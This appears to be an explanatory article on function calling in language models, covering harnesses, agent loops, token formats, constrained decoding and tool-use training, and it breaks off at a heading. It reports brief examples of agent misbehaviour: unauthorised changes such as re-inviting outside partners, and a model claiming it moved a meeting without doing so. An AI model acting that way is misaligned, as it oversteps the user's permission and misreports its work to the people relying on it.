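# Function calling and plugins in deployed language models, and the evidence that they produce goal-directed agents

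## What is function calling, and what is in dispute about it?

Function calling, which many developers call "tool calling", connects a language model to other software. The model writes a short structured message that names an operation, such as looking up a weather forecast, and supplies the details needed to perform it. A separate program reads the message, performs the operation and returns the result to the model as text. OpenAI added an early version to its chatbot ChatGPT in March 2023 in the form of plugins. Companies now use function calling to build programs they sell as AI agents, which write and test code, answer customers or manage a calendar over many steps.

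One of these products can read a forecast, find a free hour and move a meeting into it. A person who did that would be acting toward a goal, but researchers disagree about whether the software is. The dispute is hard to resolve partly because people often conflate several claims that need different evidence, and it is hard to separate those claims without knowing what each part of the system does.

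### What the model does and what other software does

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. It reads a context, which is all the tokens available to it at that moment (the user's message, the earlier conversation, any document the user has pasted in), and outputs only more tokens. OpenAI's product announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), says that all a language model can do out of the box is "emit text", and that another process is needed to follow any instructions in that text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, likewise says, "The model never runs anything on its own."

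When a chatbot sends an email, the model produces tokens that specify a recipient and a message, and another program with access to the user's account sends the email. When a chatbot books a flight, the model outputs a request for a booking, a program submits it, and the airline's system records the seat. Without that program, the same tokens would only be text. A model with no email tool can still falsely write "I have sent the email."

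A **tool** is any operation outside the model that the model can request, such as searching, changing a database, making a payment or running code. The model receives a **schema** rather than the tool's code. The schema is a machine-readable description of the tool's name, its purpose, its arguments (the details it needs) and their types. *Function calling*, OpenAI's current guide for developers, uses a weather tool as its example. The schema contains the name get_weather, a description of the tool as retrieving the current weather for a location, and two required arguments, a place and a unit of temperature. The schema is included in the context with the user's message, so adding a tool adds a little text to the model's input.

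A **function call** is structured output in which a model names a tool and gives its arguments. Given a question about the weather in Paris, the model might output a call to get_weather with Paris as the location. *Function calling using LLMs* (Prakash, 2025) describes the call as a data structure that the model passes to a separate program to execute. That program usually belongs to the application's developer, but Anthropic runs a few common tools, such as web search, on its own servers.

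A **plugin** packages such a connection for a chat product. In OpenAI's 2023 design, an outside company supplied a file describing its service and how to invoke it. The travel site Expedia and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable were among the first to do so. When a user switched on a plugin, ChatGPT put its documentation into the model's context. The packaging was new to users, but the model still wrote requests and other software acted on them.

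The **harness** is the software around the model that lists the available tools, executes the calls, returns the results and determines when to stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report on deploying agents across organisations, uses "harness" only for the part that runs the cycle of calls and results, and "scaffold" for the part that gives the model access to particular tools. Other writers use either word for all of this software.

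### One request, handled three ways

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to move an outdoor meeting from Thursday at three o'clock to Friday if the forecast shows rain.

A model with no tools can only describe the steps. It might advise the user to look up Thursday's forecast, open the calendar, find a free hour on Friday and tell the other people. This could be good advice, but the model can't check the forecast or move the meeting itself.

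If the model is given a single forecast tool, it outputs a call for Thursday afternoon, and the harness executes the call and returns an 80 percent chance of rain. The model then writes that rain is likely and that the user may want to move the meeting. Its answer now relies on a fact about the world that was not in its training data, but the user still has to move the meeting.

The model can also be given calendar tools and a harness that lets it make another call after each result. In this setup, it requests the forecast, which shows rain. With that result in its context, it requests Friday's calendar, which shows that three o'clock is busy and four o'clock is free. It outputs a call that moves the meeting to four. It then requests the calendar again, which shows the meeting at the new time, and writes a message to the user confirming the change.

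Nobody set that sequence in advance. The user never mentioned four o'clock, and a dry forecast would have ended the work after one call. The model requests an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, in a repeated cycle called the **agent loop**. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The harness appends each result to the earlier text and queries the model again, until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. One user request can lead to hundreds of calls. The model keeps no memory between queries, so it can take account of the rain only because the forecast is still in the text it reads.

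An **agent**, in the engineering sense, is a model and its harness running an agent loop on a task. Some people use the word more loosely. Prakash builds a "shopping agent" that picks one of three functions for each customer message and returns the output directly to the customer. The model doesn't choose again until the customer writes another message, so the system is at best a borderline agent under the loop definition.

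The word "agent" causes more trouble than this, because it seems to settle the question of goals in advance. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, offers a definition that many engineers would accept: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model). Willison explains that "goal" here marks a stopping condition, so that the loop does not run forever, and in the same post denies that AI agents can form goals and intentions of their own. Philosophers mean something more demanding by agency. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on the ethics of agents in software engineering, points out that they are concerned with intention and with how an agent's mental states cause what it does. Calling the meeting system an agent in Willison's sense leaves open whether it has intentions, or mental states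 that cause its actions.

### Valid calls, completed tasks and goals

Someone might claim that the meeting system's model produces valid calls, that the system completes tasks, or that the system acts toward a goal. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next.

Whether the model produces valid calls is the easiest question to check, since it mostly means comparing the output with the schema and the request. The tool must exist, and the required arguments must be present and match what the user asked for, such as Thursday's date and the right city. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong et al., 2026), a survey, treats tests of this kind as the diagnostic foundation for the rest. The best known is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which scores whether a model selects the right function and fills in its arguments correctly. Another, When2Call,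 scores whether the model correctly chooses between calling a tool and asking a question. Much of this scoring doesn't involve running a tool, so a model could get full marks without completing a task such as moving a meeting.

To find out whether the system completes tasks, an evaluator has to check the calendar afterwards, because the model's closing message may be wrong. Hu and colleagues divide tests that do this into two levels, one for finishing a task from end to end and one for working in an environment that changes as the agent acts. Even a correctly scheduled meeting does not show that everything went well.

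*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures what such a check can miss. It covers eleven models and 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, which is close to the example here, the user asks to move a review to eleven o'clock, and the guests include partners from outside the company. A test that checked only the new time would pass a system that also sent the partners new invitations, which the user had not asked for. Overall, the models met the goal in 89.2 percent of runs, and in 12.8 percent of those successful runs they also made a change that the user had not authorised.

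The second figure includes 45 tasks in which the request was deliberately ambiguous and the right response was to ask a question. The scoring counted the goal as met on those tasks whatever the model did. On the other 156 tasks, the share falls to 4.1 percent of successful runs. The models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, already have successors, so the exact rates matter less than the gap between finishing a task and doing only what the user wanted.

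Action is goal-directed when it is chosen because it is expected to help bring about an outcome, and adjusted when circumstances change. Completing a task does not show that a system acts this way. For example, a programmer could write a dozen lines of ordinary code that check the forecast every Wednesday and, if it shows rain, move the meeting to the first free hour on Friday. Most people would hesitate to say that this script had the goal of keeping people dry, even though it would complete the task as reliably as any agent.

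Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that consistent failure does not settle the question either, because a system may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it. They add that a system with a different goal could behave exactly as asked for as long as doing so was useful to it. In their view, there is no established method yet for attributing goals to such systems, although several groups have proposed formal measures.

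A single successful run can't show whether a system is pursuing the user's goal or following the usual pattern of such requests, so the evidence would have to come from how its actions change when the situation does. Suppose the tool for moving meetings returns an error. A system acting toward the goal should look for another route, perhaps by creating a new entry on Friday and deleting the old one, or at least report that the meeting has not moved. Suppose instead that the calendar entry lists an indoor room, so rain no longer matters. A system tracking the user's purpose should then leave the meeting alone or ask, whereas one following the usual pattern would move it anyway.

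Both sides accept that models can produce valid function calls, and some critics of the industry also grant that the systems complete useful tasks. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, accepts that they can write code and keep rewriting it until it works, but warns against reading "thoughtful intent" into what they produce. The dispute is about whether these systems have goals. One side sees a real step toward agency, a position that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) and *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) support. On this view, a belief is a state that represents how things are, a desire is a state that represents how they should be, and a system that has both and acts on them is a genuine agent. The other side sees text prediction connected to software. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025)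 that behind the agent-like interface is a statistical model of which words come next, built from what people have written, and that it has more in common with a library catalogue or a market than with a creature that can devise its own goals.

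## What happens when a model calls a function?

The forecast request in the meeting example is over in a few seconds, but it takes several steps.

### One call from start to finish

The harness holds a schema for each tool before the user types anything. Most developers write schemas in JSON, a text format in which braces enclose named values. One for a forecast tool might look like this:

```json
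{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "description": "Chance of rain in a city on a weekday.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": {"type": "string"},
      "day": {"enum": ["Monday", "Tuesday", "Wednesday",
                       "Thursday", "Friday"]}
    },
    "required": ["city", "day"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The "enum" line lists the only days the tool accepts, and the last setting forbids arguments that aren't in the schema. The harness sends the schemas with each request. OpenAI's servers then insert them into the system message, which comes before the conversation, in a syntax the model was trained on, according to the company's guide to function calling. Developers pay for these tokens as they do for other input.

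The model then outputs a call, which reaches the harness in roughly this form:

```json
{"id": "call_1", "name": "get_forecast",
 "arguments": {"city": "Leeds", "day": "Thursday"}}
```

The harness first parses the call, which means turning the text into data that a program can use. It then validates the call by checking that a tool called get_forecast exists, that both arguments are present and that Thursday is on the list. If so, it executes the call by querying a weather service, and appends the answer to the context:

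```json
{"call_id": "call_1", "output": {"chance_of_rain_percent": 80}}
```

Finally, the harness runs the model again on the whole context, and the model replies to the user or makes another call. The forecast the service returned is the model's only information about the weather, even if it is for the wrong city.

### The same call as tokens

The JSON above is a tidied version for developers. The model itself produces a sequence of tokens in a format that varies by company. OpenAI's format for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, is called harmony. OpenAI (2025) sets it out token by token in a guide for people who run these models on their own machines.

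Harmony divides the context into messages, each with a header and content. The header gives the message's role, which is system, developer, user, assistant or tool. If instructions conflict, the model should prioritize them in that order, so text from a tool ranks lowest. Function schemas go in the developer message, and their results come back in a tool message. The assistant's messages also have a channel. The "final" channel is for text the user will see, "analysis" is for the model's reasoning, and "commentary" is for most function calls.

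Special tokens mark the boundaries between these parts. Each is a single entry in the model's vocabulary with its own number, and the model predicts it in the same way as it predicts a word. In the meeting example, the model might first write a short analysis message noting that it needs the forecast. It would then output the following pieces in order:

| Piece | Number of the special token | What it tells the harness |
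|---|---|---|
| start marker, then "assistant" | 200006 | a new message from the model begins |
| channel marker, then "commentary" | 200005 | the channel for function calls |
| functions.get_forecast, as recipient | none (ordinary text) | which tool the message is for |
| constrain marker, then "json" | 200003 | the content will be JSON |
| message marker | 200008 | the header ends and the content begins |
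| {"city":"Leeds","day":"Thursday"} | none (ordinary text) | the arguments |
| call marker | 200012 | stop here and execute the call |

The call marker is a stop token, so when it appears, the software running the model stops generating and hands the message to the harness. The harness writes the result into a tool message addressed to the assistant, opens a new assistant message and lets the model continue. When the model answers the user directly, it instead uses the final channel and ends with a different stop token, number 200002.

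Choosing to call a tool is therefore also next-token prediction. After the channel marker, the model gives some probability to "final", some to "commentary" and a little to everything else in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Training shifts those probabilities, and a developer can override them. OpenAI's "tool_choice" setting can require a call, require a particular function or rule out calls. None of this shows that the model has no goals, because "next-token prediction" describes the form of the output, not the computation that produces the probabilities.

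Whether a model calls a function can depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as how the prompt is worded. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave small and medium-sized open models a tool that counts the heavy atoms in a molecule, and asked each question in five wordings. On one question, Qwen3-8B called the tool under four wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it counted the atoms in prose, ran out of tokens before calling the tool, and got the answer wrong. When the researchers put the tool's output in the prompt, the model answered correctly under all five wordings, so its difficulty was in making the call, not in using the result.

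This instability also affected comparisons between models. On the molecule questions, the gap in accuracy between a typical pair of models varied by 17 percentage points across the wordings when the models had to make calls, and by 2 points when they received the report. But the researchers got these results with their own plain-text call format. When they switched to the models' native format, or only changed the tool descriptions, they could no longer detect that tools made the comparisons less stable.

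### Forcing a call into the right form

Despite its name, the constrain marker only indicates that JSON will follow. OpenAI warns that a schema in the prompt influences the output but doesn't guarantee that it will match. To guarantee a match, whoever runs the model has to enforce the schema during generation, which is called **constrained decoding**. Developers usually turn it on through a setting called "strict".

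At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the remainder so that they add up to one. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability q(t) is

q(t) = p(t) / α if t is valid, and q(t) = 0 if it is not,

where α is the total probability that the model gave to valid tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call α the "feasible mass".

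The set of valid tokens changes as the output grows. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives the example of an output that so far contains only an opening brace. Under simple JSON rules, only a quotation mark, which begins a name, or a closing brace can come next. The software therefore runs a loop, described in *JSONSchemaBench* (2025). On each pass, it updates the state of the constraint, computes the mask, runs the model, samples a token that the mask allows and appends it to the output. The loop ends when the model produces its end token.

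Now suppose the model has written the forecast call as far as the opening quotation mark of the day. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each candidate is one token and that only four have any probability:

| Next token | Allowed by the schema? | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | yes | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Friday | yes | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| tomorrow | no | 0.25 | 0 |
| next | no | 0.05 | 0 |

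Here α is 0.70, and dividing 0.50 and 0.20 by it gives the last column. The call can no longer contain "tomorrow", which the tool would have rejected. But the chance of Friday, the wrong day, has risen from 20 to 29 percent. The mask allows both days because both are on the schema's list, regardless of which one the user meant.

The distortion is greater when the model puts most of its probability on an invalid token. Suppose that today is Wednesday, the user wrote "tomorrow", and the model gives 0.90 to "tomorrow", 0.06 to Friday and 0.04 to Thursday. Then α is only 0.10, and masking raises Friday to 0.60 and Thursday to 0.40. The most likely result is now a valid request for Friday, even though the model's preferred token, "tomorrow", correctly referred to Thursday.

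Reddy and colleagues show something similar with the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81, whose answer is 14. When they forced a model to answer immediately in JSON, it gave 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1. When they let it write an unconstrained draft first, then applied the constraint with the draft in the context, it put nearly all its probability on 14. On a set of school mathematics problems, drafting first raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15.2 to 39.0 percent. Models that write an analysis message before a call already do something close to this, so I expect they would gain less.

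Constrained decoding works very well for making output match a schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a model trained to follow complicated schemas matched them 93 percent of the time on the company's own test, and 100 percent of the time with constrained decoding. The output can still fail to match if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit before finishing, and OpenAI also warns that the values may be wrong.

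Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a flight-booking tool. With the setting on, the model always gives the passenger count as a number, such as 2 rather than "two", and only calls tools that exist. The guide says developers then don't need to validate and retry calls. This is true for types, but the model can still choose the wrong tool or enter the wrong value, such as two passengers when three are travelling. Constraints can also make the remaining failures worse. Willison quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who explained that a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

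Some conventions are hard to express in a schema. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a tool for creating support tickets whose schema defines the due date as a string but doesn't specify how to write the date or when a ticket needs the customer's contact details. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding a few sample calls to the tool definitions raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72 to 90 percent.

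### Several calls, failed calls and reasoning between them

A model can request several operations before it stops. In the meeting example, Thursday's forecast and Friday's calendar don't depend on each other, so the model can request both at once. The call that moves the meeting has to wait for the results. Each call has an identifier, and the harness attaches the same identifier to the result so that the model can match each result to its call.

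How the harness returns those results can affect later calls. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* advises developers to put the results of parallel calls in a single message. If they send each result in a separate message, Claude may go back to calling tools one at a time, presumably because the conversation now contains examples of that pattern.

When a call fails, the harness can return the error as text. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a weather call with no location. The harness returns a message, marked as an error, saying that the location is missing, and Claude typically tries two or three corrected calls before apologising to the user. If the weather service is down, Claude tells the user.

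These retries are weak evidence that the model is persisting toward a goal, because an error message that names the missing argument almost determines the next call. A retry can also make matters worse. Anthropic notes that a missing argument usually means that the model lacked the information, so the corrected call may contain a guess, which will pass validation if it has the right type.

The harness must also either keep or discard the model's reasoning, since the model has no memory between queries. Suppose the analysis message contains a plan to check Friday's calendar if Thursday looks wet. If the harness discards that message, the model receives the forecast of an 80 percent chance of rain without the plan that prompted the function call. It may then produce the same plan again or a different one.

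For this reason, OpenAI (2025), in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, tells developers to keep the analysis messages while the model is making calls and to drop them once it gives a final answer. Kundel (2025), in *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, asks companies that host the models to return the reasoning so that developers can pass it back in. OpenAI's own reasoning models have the same requirement.

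### Calling tools from a program

With ordinary calls, the model has to run again before it can act on a result, and every result goes into the context. The number of runs and the length of the context both grow quickly. Anthropic gives the example of a manager who asks which of 20 team members went over their travel budget. The model has to fetch each person's expenses, more than 2,000 lines in all, and then add them up by reading them.

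Alternatively, the model can write a short program that calls the tools. The program runs in an isolated environment and pauses whenever it needs a result. The harness supplies the result to the program rather than to the model, and only what the program prints at the end enters the context. In the budget example, that output is the names and totals of two or three people, about 1 kilobyte instead of 200. Anthropic found that this cut average token use on complex research tasks from 43,588 to 27,297.

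The benefit depends on the task. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* reports 38 percent fewer billed input tokens on a project-management test with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. On a customer-service test where the model made only one or two calls per turn, scores were also unchanged, but the cost rose by about 8 percent. Developers also cannot use strict mode for the tools that the program calls.

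A model that makes its calls one by one can respond to each result. When it writes a program instead, it has to specify in advance what should happen if, for example, the chance of rain is above 50 percent, and the code then applies that rule without calling the model again. Anyone looking for evidence of goals in how the system adjusts to circumstances would therefore need to read the program as well as the list of calls.

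### How much the wording matters

Schemas and templates are part of the text that the model continues, so changing a few words in them can change what it does. A user reported an example on the page where OpenAI distributes gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models. The default template listed "commentary" as a valid channel even when a request contained no tools. The user removed that word and reran parts of the Berkeley leaderboard with no tools declared in the request, and the score on simple Python functions rose from 1.8 to 36.6 percent. One score fell, from 99.9 to 93.8 percent, on a test of whether the model refrains from calling a function when none fits, but a model that outputs nothing usable also scores almost perfectly on that test.

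A tool's name also affects how reliably a model calls it. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, noticed that small models often call a tool that doesn't exist but has a plausible name. They had each model propose 32 names for a tool from its description, then renamed the tool to the proposal with the most near-duplicates among the others, on the theory that this name was the most familiar from training. Calls to these nonexistent tools fell by 80 percent. Llama-3.2-3B's score for recognising that no suitable tool was available rose from 43.6 to 60.6 percent, but Qwen2.5-3B got slightly worse at choosing several tools together.

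Descriptions can be even more influential. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that editing a tool's description, without changing what the tool did, could make GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it up to ten times as often. This gives tool suppliers an incentive to write flattering descriptions.

The name of a field can act as an instruction, because the model reads it just before writing the value. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested this on school mathematics problems by changing a field's name from "steps" to a full-sentence instruction to reason step by step, leaving the rest of the schema alone. Accuracy rose from 81.3 to 89.1 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and fell from 60.5 to 48.5 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. On a harder set of problems, most of the effects were too small to distinguish from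 chance.

Having too many tools also causes problems. By Anthropic's count, 58 tools from five common services take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. When Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.5 search for tools and load only the ones it needed, its accuracy on tests with large tool libraries rose from 79.5 to 88.1 percent. OpenAI suggests starting with fewer than 20 functions.

Most of these results come from models that are small or more than a year old, so the effects may differ in size in the strongest current models. Developers are also trying to train away this sensitivity to format. *K2-Horizon* (2026) trained a family of open models on nine combinations of formats for presenting tools and writing calls, so that the models would learn what tools are for instead of one particular syntax. In actual use, the models are shown tools in Markdown, a lightweight text format, because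 it took about 18.5 percent fewer tokens than JSON.

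## How are models trained to call functions?

A model has to learn the format of a function call, when to make one and when not to, and what to do with the result. Some training methods teach this by having the model copy actions, and others by rewarding results. This difference matters for the dispute about whether these models are goal-directed.

### Toolformer

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model produce most of its own training data. They started from GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and gave it a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. People wrote only a handful of example calls for each tool.

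The researchers showed GPT-J the example calls and looked for positions in the text where it gave a high probability to the marker that opens a call. At each position they sampled several possible calls. In the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test," for example, one call sampled just before "29" might be to a calculator, dividing 400 by 1400 and returning 0.29. They then ran every call and kept only those whose results made the next few words easier to predict.

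They measured this with a loss, which is a number that falls as the model gives more probability to the text that actually follows. If the call comes just before token i, the loss is

L(z) = −[w₀ log p(xᵢ) + w₁ log p(xᵢ₊₁) + w₂ log p(xᵢ₊₂) + …]

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and p is the probability that the model gives it after reading z and all the earlier text. The weights w shrink from 1/3 for the first token to 1/15 for the fifth, and are zero after that, so a call has to help almost immediately. The researchers kept a call if

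L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result, and τ is a threshold they set for each tool. L⁻ is the lower of two losses, one with z empty and one with z containing the call but no result. Without that second comparison, a call could pass the filter just because its own text hinted at what came next.

Suppose GPT-J gives "29" a probability of 0.05 without the calculator's result and 0.60 with it, and the other tokens don't change. The loss falls by a third of log(0.60/0.05), or about 0.83. The call would pass a threshold of 0.5 but fail a threshold of 1. Raising the calculator's threshold from 0.5 to 1 cut the number of training examples from 3,680 to 994.

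The filter's scores were reasonable but imperfect. It gave a negative score to a calculation that divided a number of patients by a percentage, but it gave 0.92 to a search for "Fast train success" that returned facts about a pop single unrelated to the page.

The researchers inserted the surviving calls into the original texts and trained GPT-J further on them. They then tested it on three sets of arithmetic word problems, with these percentages correct:

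| Model | Parameters | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6.7 billion | 7.5 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Toolformer, calls disabled | 6.7 billion | 14.8 | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| Toolformer | 6.7 billion | 40.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 |
| OPT | 66 billion | 6.0 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 14.0 | 10.0 | 19.8 |

Toolformer used the calculator on 97.9 percent of these problems, partly because the software started a call whenever the marker that opens a call was among the ten most likely tokens. On a set of web questions, this rule produced a call every time, although the model ranked the marker first on only 8.5 percent of them.

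Toolformer also couldn't use one tool's output as another tool's input. The researchers had sampled each call independently, so the training data contained no examples of chained calls, and they allowed at most one call per question. In the meeting example, Toolformer could have looked up the forecast but could not then have used the calendar.

### Copying example trajectories

To teach a model sequences of calls through supervised training, developers collect **trajectories**, each of which records, in order, all the model outputs, calls and results from one attempt at a task. Training raises the probability of each token the assistant wrote, given everything before it. A trajectory for the meeting task would teach the model, for example, to request the forecast after reading the user's message and to request Friday's calendar after reading that rain is likely.

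Tool results stay in the context, but developers usually exclude them from the loss. Otherwise training would also push the model to predict that the weather service returns 80 percent. The model has no basis for predicting that figure, so this would train it to make up results, and the harness will supply the real ones anyway.

Trajectories written by people are expensive, so most are now synthetic. For *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated about 2,000 synthetic trajectories. In some scenarios, one language model played the agent, another the customer and a third the tools, using a small invented database to answer calls. In others, the agent called real tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting tools to models. Human annotators and another model then removed the invalid trajectories.

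Min, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *GOAT*, create the function calls in a training example before the request. They argue that a model that writes the request first and then looks for the right calls mostly succeeds on requests it could already handle, which makes the data too easy. Their method finds tools whose outputs can serve as inputs to other tools, chooses a connected group of up to four, executes the calls, and then has a model write a request that the whole sequence would satisfy. In the meeting example, this would mean running the forecast, calendar and move calls first and writing the user's message last. Summarising finished work is easier than planning it, so the method can produce examples that the model couldn't have solved. However, a sequence chosen because it runs smoothly gives little practice in recovering from errors.

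### Calling, asking or declining

If every training example contains a call, the model learns to call a function whatever the user wants. OpenAI's guide to fine-tuning illustrates this with an imaginary drone, whose functions include one for rejecting a request. GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, chose the right function for all ten easy requests, two of which it had to reject. When given ten impossible requests that were close to things the drone could do, it rejected only six. Asked to "initiate following on social media", it switched on the mode in which the drone follows its user around.

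*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) provides a test and a training set for deciding whether to call a tool. The model must call a tool, ask a follow-up question, say that it can't help, or answer directly. A direct answer is always wrong, because every question needs information that only a tool could provide.

The researchers made the questions from requests that already had a correct call. For cases that called for a follow-up question, they picked a required argument and had a language model rewrite the request without it. In the meeting example, that would be a request for a forecast that doesn't name the city. For cases that called for declining, they asked for a related question that the tool could not answer, such as a request for a student's grades when the only tool retrieves student records. These near misses are harder than the mismatches in earlier tests, where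 the tool often had nothing to do with the question.

After supervised training on ordinary tool-use data, a model with eight billion parameters chose the right kind of response 49.1 percent of the time. Adding the new examples to that data raised the figure to 68.2 percent, but the model became too cautious, and its score on a separate test of making correct calls fell from 62.2 to 57.5 percent.

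Preference training avoided most of this loss. The model sees a better and a worse response to the same request, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. Half of the pairs contrasted the right kind of response with a wrong kind. The other half contrasted a correct call with a faulty one, so that the model would not learn to avoid calls. The eight-billion-parameter model scored 70.0 percent on choosing the right kind of response and 62.5 percent on making correct calls. When it had no tools, it tried to call one in 1.2 percent of cases, down from 19 percent. A smaller model still lost some accuracy on calls.

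Small open models may still be poor at deciding when to call a function without specific training. Cai, Hu and colleagues (*RealControlBench*, 2026) turned the When2Call questions into open-ended ones and gave them to three models with eight or nine billion parameters, which made the right decision in only 26 to 39 percent of cases. Adding an instruction that described the desired behaviour raised this to between 40 and 66 percent. None of the three models is recent, and the strongest current ones probably do much better.

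Developers can also teach a model to decline questions by rewarding it for doing so. *K2-Horizon* trained a model on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for declining. If a question certainly has an answer, guessing earns a higher reward on average than declining whenever the model is more than 25% likely to be right. The training set also included questions with no good answer, where declining earned the full reward, so the best policy also depends on how likely the model thinks it is that a question has no good answer.

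### Rewarding whole attempts

**Reinforcement learning** makes a model's outputs more likely when they lead to higher reward. For tool use, the model attempts a task in a working environment and a program or another model scores the outcome, so nobody has to supply the right sequence of calls.

Zhao and colleagues and the K2-Horizon team both use versions of a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares each attempt with the rest of the group. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

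Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model attempts the meeting task four times, and the reward is 1 if the meeting ends up in a free slot on Friday and 0 otherwise:

| Attempt | What the model does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks forecast, checks Friday, moves meeting to four | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Checks forecast, moves meeting to three, which is busy | 0 | −1 |
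| 3 | Makes no calls, writes that the meeting has moved | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Checks forecast, checks Monday by mistake, checks Friday, moves meeting to four | 1 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives the advantages in the last column. Leaving out a correction for changes in the model since it made the attempts, training then adjusts the model to increase

(1/4) × the sum over attempts of [Aᵢ × average log probability of the model's own tokens in attempt i]

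The update therefore raises the probability of every token the model wrote in attempts 1 and 4, and lowers the probability of every token it wrote in attempts 2 and 3. As in supervised training, tokens in the tool results are left out of the calculation.

This method gives every call in an attempt the same credit, whether or not the call helped. The pointless look at Monday's calendar gets the same +1 as the call that moved the meeting, and the sensible forecast check in attempt 2 gets −1. The method works because training repeats it over a great many attempts. The forecast check appears in two successes and one failure here, so its net credit is positive. Looking at Monday's calendar should appear in failures about as often as in successes, so its gains and losses should roughly cancel out.

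If all the attempts at a task succeed or all of them fail, every reward equals the mean and the model has nothing to learn from. The K2-Horizon team discards these groups of attempts, so a task is useful only if the model succeeds on some attempts but not all.

### What reinforcement learning adds

*MUA-RL* allows a direct comparison with imitation. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 165 customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. GPT-4o played the customer, the calls changed a real database, and the model made eight attempts at each task. The reward was 1 if it completed the task and 0 if it didn't, with no partial credit for well-formed calls. The researchers tested their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, with and without each stage of training. The percentages below come from a later set of customer-service tasks and from the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function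 Calling Leaderboard:

| Training | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Berkeley multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 50.2 | 23.5 | 24.8 | 19.6 |
| Imitation only | 58.2 | 31.1 | 19.3 | 26.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 61.6 | 41.0 | 28.1 | 19.3 |
| Both | 67.3 | 45.4 | 28.3 | 28.4 |

Telecom is the most informative of the three customer-service columns because the reinforcement learning included no telecom tasks. Imitation lowered the model's telecom score, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 3.5 points above the untrained model's. The share of individual requirements that the model met on these tasks rose more, from 23.7 to 45.1 percent. On the Berkeley test, by contrast, most of the improvement came from imitation, and reinforcement learning on its own produced none.

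Developers now do this on a much larger scale. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another open model, describes reinforcement learning algorithms that let the model learn continuously from long interactions. The K2-Horizon team took a model with 375 billion parameters, trained separate copies for search, office work, tool use and other domains, and merged them. The tool-use copy made 128 attempts at each task, and its reward combined checks on the final state of a database with another model's judgement. Over 100 updates, its average score rose from 47.3 to 53.0 percent.

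Better formatting can't explain that gain, because the model produced only 81 malformed calls out of 4.74 million. Its average attempt did grow longer, from 13.4 to 19.3 turns. For the copy trained on office work, by contrast, about half of the apparent improvement in training reward came from avoiding penalties for faulty calls rather than from solving more tasks.

The same copy's results suggest that reinforcement learning made existing abilities more reliable more than it created new ones. The copy's success rate on a single attempt rose from 73.3 to 89.3 percent. But even at the start, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 90.7 percent of tasks, so the model could already solve most of them occasionally. That figure rose to 98.1 percent by the end, which means the model also solved some tasks on which every attempt had previously failed.

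### From rewarded outcomes to goals

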